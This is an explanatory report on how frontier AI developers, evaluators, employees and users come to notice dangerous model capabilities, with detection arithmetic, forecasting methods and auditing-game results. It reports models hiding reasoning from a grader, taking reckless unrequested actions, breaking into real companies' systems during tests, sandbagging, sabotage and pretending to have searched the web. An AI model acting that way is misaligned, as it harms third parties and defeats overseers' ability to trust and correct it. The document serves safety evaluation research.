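# Who first notices unexpected dangerous capabilities in frontier AI models

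## The people who could notice, and what each can see

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, whether or not the public can use them yet. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build them by training very large neural networks on very large amounts of data. A model's skills come out of this training instead of being programmed one by one, so staff have to find out what the model can do by testing and using it. Sometimes they find something dangerous that they had not expected.

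A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens an obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm. For example, a model that gives good laboratory advice changes little for someone without a laboratory, but possibly a great deal for a trained biologist who has one.

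A capability surprise is a dangerous capability that the developer had not predicted when the model first showed it. A capability that astonishes the public doesn't count if the developer expected it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a mild case. Red-teamers, who probe a model for flaws by acting as its adversaries, found that the speech model GPT-4o would sometimes answer in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI had not intended this and learned of it from the testing. It falls short of severe harm, although voice imitation can be used for fraud.

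Capability differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do unprompted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of a capability. An unreleased model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules, based on what it could do if someone directed it to. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview provides an example of a propensity. On rare occasions, it took reckless, excessive measures that nobody had asked for to finish a difficult task, according to Anthropic documentation reprinted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

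Anyone who watches a model for long enough will usually notice its propensities, but a capability can go unseen for months until somebody asks for it in the right way. A propensity can also reveal a capability, since a model that oversteps its instructions may show an ability that nobody had tested for.

### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research (training), internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (release). Claude Mythos Preview went through all three, and its dates give an idea of how much time each group of people has to notice a dangerous capability.

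During training, only the researchers running it and the internal evaluation team, which tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities, are in a position to notice. They can examine checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and set up automatic monitors, but they may still look in the wrong place. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the model in one training episode reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader and left that reasoning out of its scratchpad, the working notes it writes as it goes. Someone who read only the scratchpad would not have noticed this reasoning.

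Anthropic opened the first early version of Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026, after reviewing its alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matched what the developer intended. Engineers, researchers and other employees whose job is not to test for dangerous capabilities could then give the model real work, with real tools, inside the company's systems. IST notes that nearly all of the severe incidents with Mythos Preview came from these earlier internal versions. But because the model was so reliable, staff came to give it more freedom and check on it less often than they had with earlier models, so oversight did not increase in proportion to use.

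Staff who use a model internally can notice behaviour that formal tests miss. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed unwanted behaviour that its existing pre-release tests had not caught. The company paused access and built new tests based on what it had seen.

Testing by outsiders usually comes late and overlaps with internal use. The testers are either government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or outside evaluators, which are non-government organisations or individual experts, with or without a contract. METR and Apollo Research are two of the best-known outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that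 Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the appropriate time for most evaluations is 20 business days or more.

Outsiders sometimes get access earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI went further in November 2026, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work on its premises, under protocols that provide for discussions with employees.

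Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's tests and known risks, is dated 7 April, six weeks after the model's first internal use. For most people outside the company, it was the first detailed account of what the model could do. The model's release was limited. Release usually adds users to the people who could notice a dangerous capability, along with possible victims, who may never have used the model. A model can also harm someone before it reaches users. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

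### Elicitation

A model's first response to a request rarely demonstrates everything it can do. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and much of what an observer sees depends on how much elicitation they can do.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find a security hole in a piece of software may find that the model refuses to try. The refusal reflects its safety training and is almost no evidence about its ability, so she asks the developer for a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, even a harmful one. If this version tries and fails, she can rewrite the prompt, give it a terminal in which to run code, and let it work for hours instead of minutes. It might then succeed one time in twenty. If the developer allows it, she can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples of the task, which may raise the success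 rate again. Success at any stage establishes the capability, but if the model keeps failing, she has learned only that this much effort was not enough.

Evaluators call a dangerous capability that a test fails to detect a false negative, and the number of false negatives depends largely on how much access evaluators have to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send questions and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and may include fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, evaluators can inspect the whole model, and can read and alter its internal signals as it runs. Attacks on the model's internals can uncover capabilities that questioning it misses entirely.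 White-box access also exposes the developer's trade secrets, which is the main reason companies give for withholding it.

Evaluators are also constrained by time. The same paper says that with three weeks or less, they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed. Some elicitation is out of reach for outsiders however much time they have. To find out how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm, OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outside assessors to review the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations beyond the large AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments.

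### Five positions compared

The table describes typical arrangements. Individual contracts and companies differ, and the entries on trials are rough orderings, since no one publishes comparable counts.

| Position | When they get access | How deep it is | How many trials | Special knowledge | Power to stop or publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation team | From training onwards | Potentially everything, including unfinished versions and internals | As many as the computing budget and the release date allow | How the company trained the model and what it expected | Recommends; executives decide. Publishes through the system card |
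| Government institute | Usually shortly before release, and again after it | Often versions with reduced safeguards; in the US, classified testing too | What fits into days or weeks | National security expertise, some of it secret | Advises the developer and warns government; publishes some results |
| Outside evaluator | Days or weeks before release; without a contract, mostly after it | Mostly black-box, sometimes with the chain of thought | Few before release | A specialist field, independent methods, comparison between companies | Cannot stop a release; often needs approval to publish findings on unreleased models |
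| Rank-and-file employee | From the first internal use | The working model with real tools; for some, training records as well | Many, as ordinary work and not as tests | How the company's systems normally behave | Can raise an alarm internally; confidentiality duties limit publication |
| User or victim | Users after release; victims occasionally before | The finished product with its safeguards; a victim may see only the effects | By far the most, nearly all unplanned | Their own trade, systems and losses | Cannot stop a release; can speak publicly |

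The internal evaluation team has the best view in most columns, and it also influences where others look. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, because they see the early results first and know what the company expects of the model. External testers then narrow or widen the list. This is a sensible way to use a scarce week of expert time, but it carries the developer's expectations into the external tests, which may therefore miss capabilities the developer did not expect.

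People who are well placed to notice a dangerous capability don't necessarily have the authority to hold back a model's release. At OpenAI, the tester who finds the capability is several steps away from the person who has that authority. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

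Government institutes can draw on expertise that companies cannot easily hire. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from across the government can take part in the evaluations. The stated aim is "voluntary product improvements", so the evaluations fall well short of a veto.

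Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that thousands of people outside AI companies are willing to test models, far more than any company could employ or contract, and that their differing backgrounds help to find blind spots. They add that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms, but this claim is about technologies in general and harms that have already happened. A dangerous capability can exist for a long time without harming anyone, and the public cannot find it while the model stays inside the company. Even after release, the safeguards on a finished product can hide what the underlying model can do. Many companies' terms of service also forbid this kind of testing. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for independent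 testers.

### Four steps of noticing

"Who noticed first?" sounds like a question with a single answer, but noticing takes four steps, and different people can be first at each.

Observing means seeing the evidence, such as an odd answer, a strange log entry or a server that has gone down. Understanding means recognising that the evidence points to a dangerous capability. Passing on means telling someone who can act on that understanding, such as the executive who decides on release. Disclosing means telling people outside the organisation who ought to know, such as a regulator, another company at risk or the public.

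Suppose a biologist on a one-week contract sees a model propose an unfamiliar laboratory method and writes it down as a curiosity. A member of the internal evaluation team reads her notes and understands their importance because he knows that last year's models could not do this. His manager tells the executives, and months later a journalist publishes the finding. Each of the four was the first to do one of these things, but the biologist, who saw the evidence first, understood its importance least.

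Understanding can be the hardest of these, because it takes a judgement about the world as well as about the model. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage task. Someone who had seen only one of these results could reasonably have been alarmed or unconcerned, depending on which one it was.

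When outside assessors are ready to publish, contracts can limit what they say. OpenAI requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements and get its written approval before publishing, and its contract excerpts treat even the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore opens with a notice that the company's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR obtained better terms for its report on the four developers, which no company could veto. Each company could still redact its own non-public information and, until it approved such material for the report, could leave the exercise without any public notice. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its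 judgement calls.

Employees have contracts too. Whistleblowers are insiders who report danger or wrongdoing to a regulator, the public or a protected internal channel because their managers will not act. Some laws protect them from retaliation.

### Four states of a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability can be in one of four states, depending on how far people have got in noticing it. In each of the invented examples, the same model can take over a waterworks' pumps.

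- An unseen capability is one that the model has but that no person has yet observed. *Nobody has ever given the model a task that involves industrial controls.*
- A missed signal is evidence that someone saw but that was not understood, or did not reach the people able to act on it. *A tester watches the model seize the pumps in a simulation, takes it for a bug and restarts the program.*
- A disputed finding is evidence that decision-makers have seen and read as less serious than some of their staff do. *The evaluation team wants to delay release; the executives study the same logs and conclude that no real waterworks is so badly defended.*
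- A suppressed finding is evidence that decision-makers understand and keep from those who ought to know. *The executives accept that the danger is real and strike the result from the system card.*

A capability can move from one state to another, and not always in this order. It is still unseen if a log contains the whole episode at the waterworks but no one has opened the log. A retrospective review, which searches old test records for events that nobody noticed when they happened, can reveal such a case long afterwards.

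It is harder in practice to tell a disputed finding from a suppressed one, because the difference depends on what the decision-makers believed. An executive may leave a paragraph out of a system card because they think the evaluation team is wrong, or despite knowing it is right. Outsiders, and often other employees, can't tell which happened unless someone produces the internal emails.

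## Theory: how access, skill and number of trials decide who sees it first

A person's chance of seeing a dangerous capability depends on how many times they try the model and how likely each try is to reveal it. Access and skill both raise the chance per try. A short formula combines the two numbers and explains a good deal about why different people notice different things.

### The chance of seeing it at least once

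Suppose a behaviour appears with probability p in each run of a model, and that the runs are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. A single run misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p. Two runs both miss it with probability (1 − p)², and n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, this chance is very nearly 1 − e^(−np), so it depends on np, the average number of sightings in n runs. If np is 1, the chance is 63%, and if np is 3, it is 95%. A tester who wants to be 95% sure of seeing a behaviour therefore needs about 3/p runs. A tester who has seen nothing in n runs can rule out, with the same confidence, only rates above about 3/n. For example, a tester with 1,000 clean runs cannot rule out a failure that happens once in 400 runs.

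Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs of the company's own cybersecurity tests, carried out after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Anthropic found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The incidents were spread over six runs, so p is 6/141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the behaviour has about a 4% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 runs, and a tester needs about 70,400 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Each of the six runs with incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

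The figure of 1 in 23,500 is not a reliable estimate of the true rate, partly because four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise, whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. If we count incidents instead of runs, the rate halves and the tester needs about 140,800 runs.

Clustering also changes how a tester should divide her runs among exercises. If only one of 1,000 exercises can trigger the behaviour, and does so in 4.3% of attempts, a tester who tries every exercise once has a 4.3% chance of seeing it. If she instead runs one randomly chosen exercise 1,000 times, her chance is 0.1%, because she has almost certainly picked the wrong one. The average rate and the number of runs are the same in both cases.

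Conditions also varied. The incidents involved three different models and happened only because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. The models got in using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. With the network sealed, the same models would have caused no incidents, so the rate depends on both the models' abilities and their circumstances.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had overlooked, which brought the total to seven runs. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first figure, although the events are almost the same. The larger pool includes many tests and training logs unrelated to hacking, where the behaviour had little chance to occur.

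Finally, a run helps only if someone looks at it. If a reader recognises a fraction q of the cases, the chance of noticing the capability in any one run falls from p to pq. Evidence of the January incident went unrecognised in Anthropic's records for seven months, so q was zero, although the number of runs was very large by then.

### Directed search

An expert raises p by choosing tasks that call for the behaviour and by using elicitation.

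*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations. Five million ordinary conversations have a 39% chance of showing it at least once. If an expert's prompts bring it out one time in twenty, each of her attempts is 500,000 times as likely to show it as an ordinary conversation, and she has a 64% chance of seeing it within twenty attempts.

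Anthropic's follow-up work shows how large the effect can be. Its staff built a simulated version of the hacking exercise, in which an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. In 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. At that rate, two runs give a 97% chance of seeing one. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and at those rates eight or nine runs are enough for a 95% chance. The comparison with 70,400 is loose because "severely harmful" here covered more than break-ins, including faking an identity, and because the models often recognised that the environment was a simulation.

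A more important reservation is that the auditor knew what to look for because the incidents had already happened. Before them, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Directed search greatly raises p for behaviours that somebody has thought of, but it doesn't raise p for others, and it uses up runs that could have gone to more varied tests.

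A larger number of trials can also outweigh skill. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) imagined a red-teamer with a fixed budget, who can buy attack prompts from a cheap model or a tenth to a hundredth as many from a stronger one. In one example, the stronger model wrote better attacks, but buying ten times as many from the cheap model was still more effective. An expert with a hundredth of the trials has to raise p, the chance of success per trial, more than a hundredfold to have the better chance of finding the capability first.

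Access to a model's internals can raise p in a different way, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked once, but to 74% when asked each question 10,000 times. To avoid so much repetition, they altered the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for this by counting an answer as a thousandth if the altered model gave it 1,000 times as often as the original. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have had a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. The study measured failures to refuse rather than new skills, but the same arithmetic applies to both, so people who hold a model's weights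 have an advantage in finding either.

Outsiders with black-box access have a partial substitute. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) notes that red-teaming finds failures without measuring how common they are. Its method keeps the most severe fraction of a batch of responses, generates new prompts near the ones that caused them, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth, four rounds reach events with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations per estimate, on models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the behaviours studied were harmless, such as runaway answers, which are easy to rank by length. Testers looking for a dangerous skill often have no similar scale for judging whether they are getting closer to it.

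### Which position each factor favours

The formula also applies when several groups use a model at the same time. A group that makes r trials a day, each with probability p of showing the behaviour, expects rp sightings a day. Its chance of seeing the behaviour first is its share of all the groups' expected sightings. The figures below are invented. A "suspected" capability is one that testers have thought to look for.

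| Group | Trials a day | Chance per trial, suspected | Sightings a day | Chance per trial, unsuspected | Sightings a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation team | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |
| Government institutes and outside evaluators | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 | 1 in 10 million | 0.000001 |
| Rank-and-file employees | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 |
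| Users, after release | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Before release, the internal evaluation team has a 66% chance of being first to see a suspected capability. The institutes and outside evaluators together have a 33% chance, and employees have less than 1%. If nobody suspects the capability, everyone has the same chance per trial, so only the number of trials matters, and employees are first 99% of the time.

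But the employees may take 100 days on average to see the capability. If internal use lasts six weeks, there is a 65% chance that no employee or tester has seen it by the time the model is released. Users then see it within about a day, even with safeguards that block 99 attempts in 100, as assumed in the table.

Directed search favours the internal evaluation team and the specialists, while a large number of trials favours employees and then users. Access mostly helps the internal team. A government institute with secret knowledge has an advantage because it may suspect capabilities that nobody else would know to look for.

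The formula is crude because some users are specialists who search on purpose, and employees' work may resemble the dangerous task more closely than a random conversation does. It also doesn't cover whether observers understand what they saw. Still, the result depends on whether anybody suspected the capability, which raises the question of why developers so often don't suspect it.

### Why specific abilities are hard to predict

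Developers can predict some things about a new model very well, such as its loss, which is roughly its average error in predicting text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), while particular skills can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with under 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the 13-billion version and 80% for the 175-billion version. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day.

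The game AI Dungeon provides an early example of abilities that stayed hidden until someone asked for them. Its makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players discovered that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a dispute among researchers about how real the jumps are. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly beyond a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from the scoring. If a task takes ten steps and the test gives credit only when all ten are right, steady improvement in the underlying skill can produce a sharp rise in the score. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time passes 0.6% of the time. At 80% per step it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60% of the time.

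This explanation can't account for every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice tests took off only once the loss had fallen below a certain level, even when the tests were re-scored with continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where jumps remain, such as modular arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the question as open.

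For someone watching for danger, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because harm is often pass/fail too. A break-in that needs ten steps does no damage if the model fails at the ninth. If the scoring explanation is right, a developer who measures progress on each step has a fair chance of foreseeing the danger, but one who counts only completed break-ins will still be surprised.

Recent work has made the first kind of measurement more practical. Small models often score close to zero on a hard test, which leaves no trend to extend to larger ones. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave small models hints, such as the opening of a worked solution. Scores then rose smoothly with the size of both the hint and the model, and a curve fitted to both could predict how a large model would do without a hint. Across several families of models and three tests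 of mathematics and general knowledge, the median prediction error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The method would help a developer predict when a named dangerous skill will arrive, but only if someone has already written a test for it and, usually, worked solutions.

Abilities can also jump when the model hasn't changed. The *International AI Safety Report* describes models that became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. A new prompting trick or tool raises p for everyone who learns of it, possibly months after pre-release tests found nothing. If it raises p from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the ability at least once drops from 30 million to 3,000.

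### Forecasting behaviours too rare to test for

A developer that can name the behaviour it fears may be able to estimate the risk without ever seeing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, borrowed a method for this from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as the worst flood in a century.

1. Take a few hundred test prompts and measure each one's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour. A prompt that seems to fail every time may in fact succeed once in a million tries. The model's own probabilities for a particular harmful answer can reveal this, and so can repeated sampling.
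2. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of S, the fraction of prompts that score higher. Under fairly general conditions these points lie close to a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line. In a deployment with n prompts, the most dangerous one should be about where S = 1/n, which gives a score of ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert this score back into a probability.

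Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend holds, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

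The same forecasts give the chance of at least one harmful output in the whole deployment, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier detection formula, with a separate p for each prompt.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

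| What they forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
| How often a prompt exceeds a set danger level | 0.76 to 0.84 (about 6 to 7) | 3.31 to 4.04 (about 2,000 to 11,000) |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 320) |

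Most forecasts were much more accurate than the average error, a factor of 50, suggests. Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind, and the extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average.

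All this assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of what users will send. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when they aren't. If one prompt in 100,000 is especially dangerous, a test set of 1,000 has a 1% chance of containing one, while a deployment of a million will contain about ten. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. They propose training models so that their worst failures fall on the line, which cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

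Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took a more direct approach. They cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehaviour. This gives the developer, before release, some of the many trials that users would provide. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, on the categories where both applied. The conversations also look real to the model. An automated judge classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

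The simulation can also find misbehaviour that nobody has named. Looking back, Williams and colleagues found that it would have exposed, before release, GPT-5.1's new habit of using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. But their forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do the same was 21 times too low. Old conversations are also a poor guide to a model with new capabilities, because users won't have asked for things that earlier models couldn't do.

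Developers have the best data for such forecasts, but outsiders can make rougher ones. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private conversations, and 2.44 using WildChat, a public collection of older chats.

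## Controlled experiments: what testers find with different access

The detection formula shows that better access raises a tester's chance of noticing a capability, but not by how much. Researchers can measure the effect by planting a secret in a model and counting how often testers find it. In an auditing game, a red team trains the secret into the model, and a blue team that knows nothing about the training looks for it. The organisers know what the secret is, so they can score both misses and false alarms.

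### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers). Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, and four teams are too few to show which tools helped. Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start over each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agent could chat with the model, inspect its internals and search its training data, but it often fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled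 their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

That is less than it sounds, because by the detection formula, just four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, have a 43% chance of including at least one success. Either the agents kept making the same mistakes, or the pooling often failed to pick the right answer out of the wrong ones.

Winning depended mainly on inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data, which the developer can do but an outside evaluator with black-box access cannot. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may overstate their ability. The agents also sometimes lost track of a long investigation in a way that people wouldn't, so they are an imperfect guide to what human testers need.

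AuditBench makes the advantage of deeper access look less certain. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All were also trained not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per attempt.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% by using a helper model to write many varied prompts, without giving the agent any view of the internals. Tools that read or alter the internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model. On models with the most effective training against confession, these tools did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone.

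Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent followed false leads from noisy readings and sometimes misread the right evidence when it had it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger investigator might use the same tools more effectively. Access to a model's internals probably helps mainly people who know how to interpret them.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A human auditor, who does similar work in the company's real audits, then classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

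The automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but its overall report left out the other two saboteurs, whose average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models. The auditor caught them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

This was a fairly easy test. The saboteurs had no training in avoiding detection, and they sometimes misbehaved in coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

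### Models that under-perform in tests

These games mostly concern propensities, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) looked at hidden capabilities. Sandbagging is when a model conceals how capable it is, for example by doing badly in tests on purpose. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, gave five models to a blue team of three or four people. Two of the models under-performed and three were benign.

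The blue team first had 160 person-hours to question the models and inspect their internals. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also train them further. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Under-performs on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Under-performs on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
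| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. The team probably exaggerated its confidence that models were sandbagging, because the rules required at least 90% confidence for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a benign one, but this doesn't explain why it suspected the wrong models.

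Outside-only testing did worst. The team read transcripts and tried many prompts, found nothing suspicious about Cedar, and concluded that it was the only one of the five models fit for release. One prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking test by 8 percentage points, which helped the team catch Oak. But prompts often raised benign models' scores at least as much, so the method also produced many of the false alarms.

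Inspecting the model's internals gave better evidence, but the team largely ignored it. The team used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal signals for signs of deception. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to harmless quirks in other models, such as a habit of using double negatives. The team had no good way to tell which readings to trust.

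Further training recovered the most. After training on a single correct solution to a task, Cedar performed at its full ability on that kind of task. Taylor and colleagues found after the game that the same method would have raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but the team had run out of time to try it on the hacking test. Training on other tasks made no difference to Oak's hacking, so the team wrongly cleared Oak.

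Benign models sometimes improved as well. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and the team continued to suspect it of sandbagging. Undoing sandbagging is therefore easier than proving it happened. Whether the model was sandbagging hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what it can do, because the higher score is informative in both cases.

This favours people who are allowed to fine-tune the model, mainly the developer and any outsiders whose contracts permit it. They also need a correct solution to train on. Open-ended research may not have one, and nobody will have prepared one for an unsuspected capability.

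One team and a handful of models are too few to establish reliable detection rates. In an easier practice game with 40 person-hours, the team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The red team also directly trained the models to underperform, and sandbagging that arises by accident might be easier to spot or harder to undo.

### The limits of planted secrets

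Unlike a real surprise, a planted secret is something the organisers thought of. The blue team knows that there may be something to find and roughly what kind of thing it is. The games therefore measure the detection formula's p for a suspected behaviour. They give very little evidence of how often a tester would find, by chance, an ability that nobody had imagined.

Expecting to find something can also mislead testers. Yew was a copy of the small model the blue team had as a trusted reference, padded to look larger without changing how it worked. The team thought there was a 95% chance it was sandbagging, partly because it performed worse than they expected of a larger model.

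AuditBench's scoring makes the problem worse. Its models had odd behaviours that the organisers had neither planted nor removed. If an agent discovered one, the scoring would have counted this unexpected finding as a wrong guess.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them tends to leave readable traces in a model's internals. But a model trained not to confess may be harder to question than one that picked up a dangerous skill by accident. The games are therefore better for comparing tools than for estimating how many unexpected capabilities real testers miss.

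### How much effort elicitation takes

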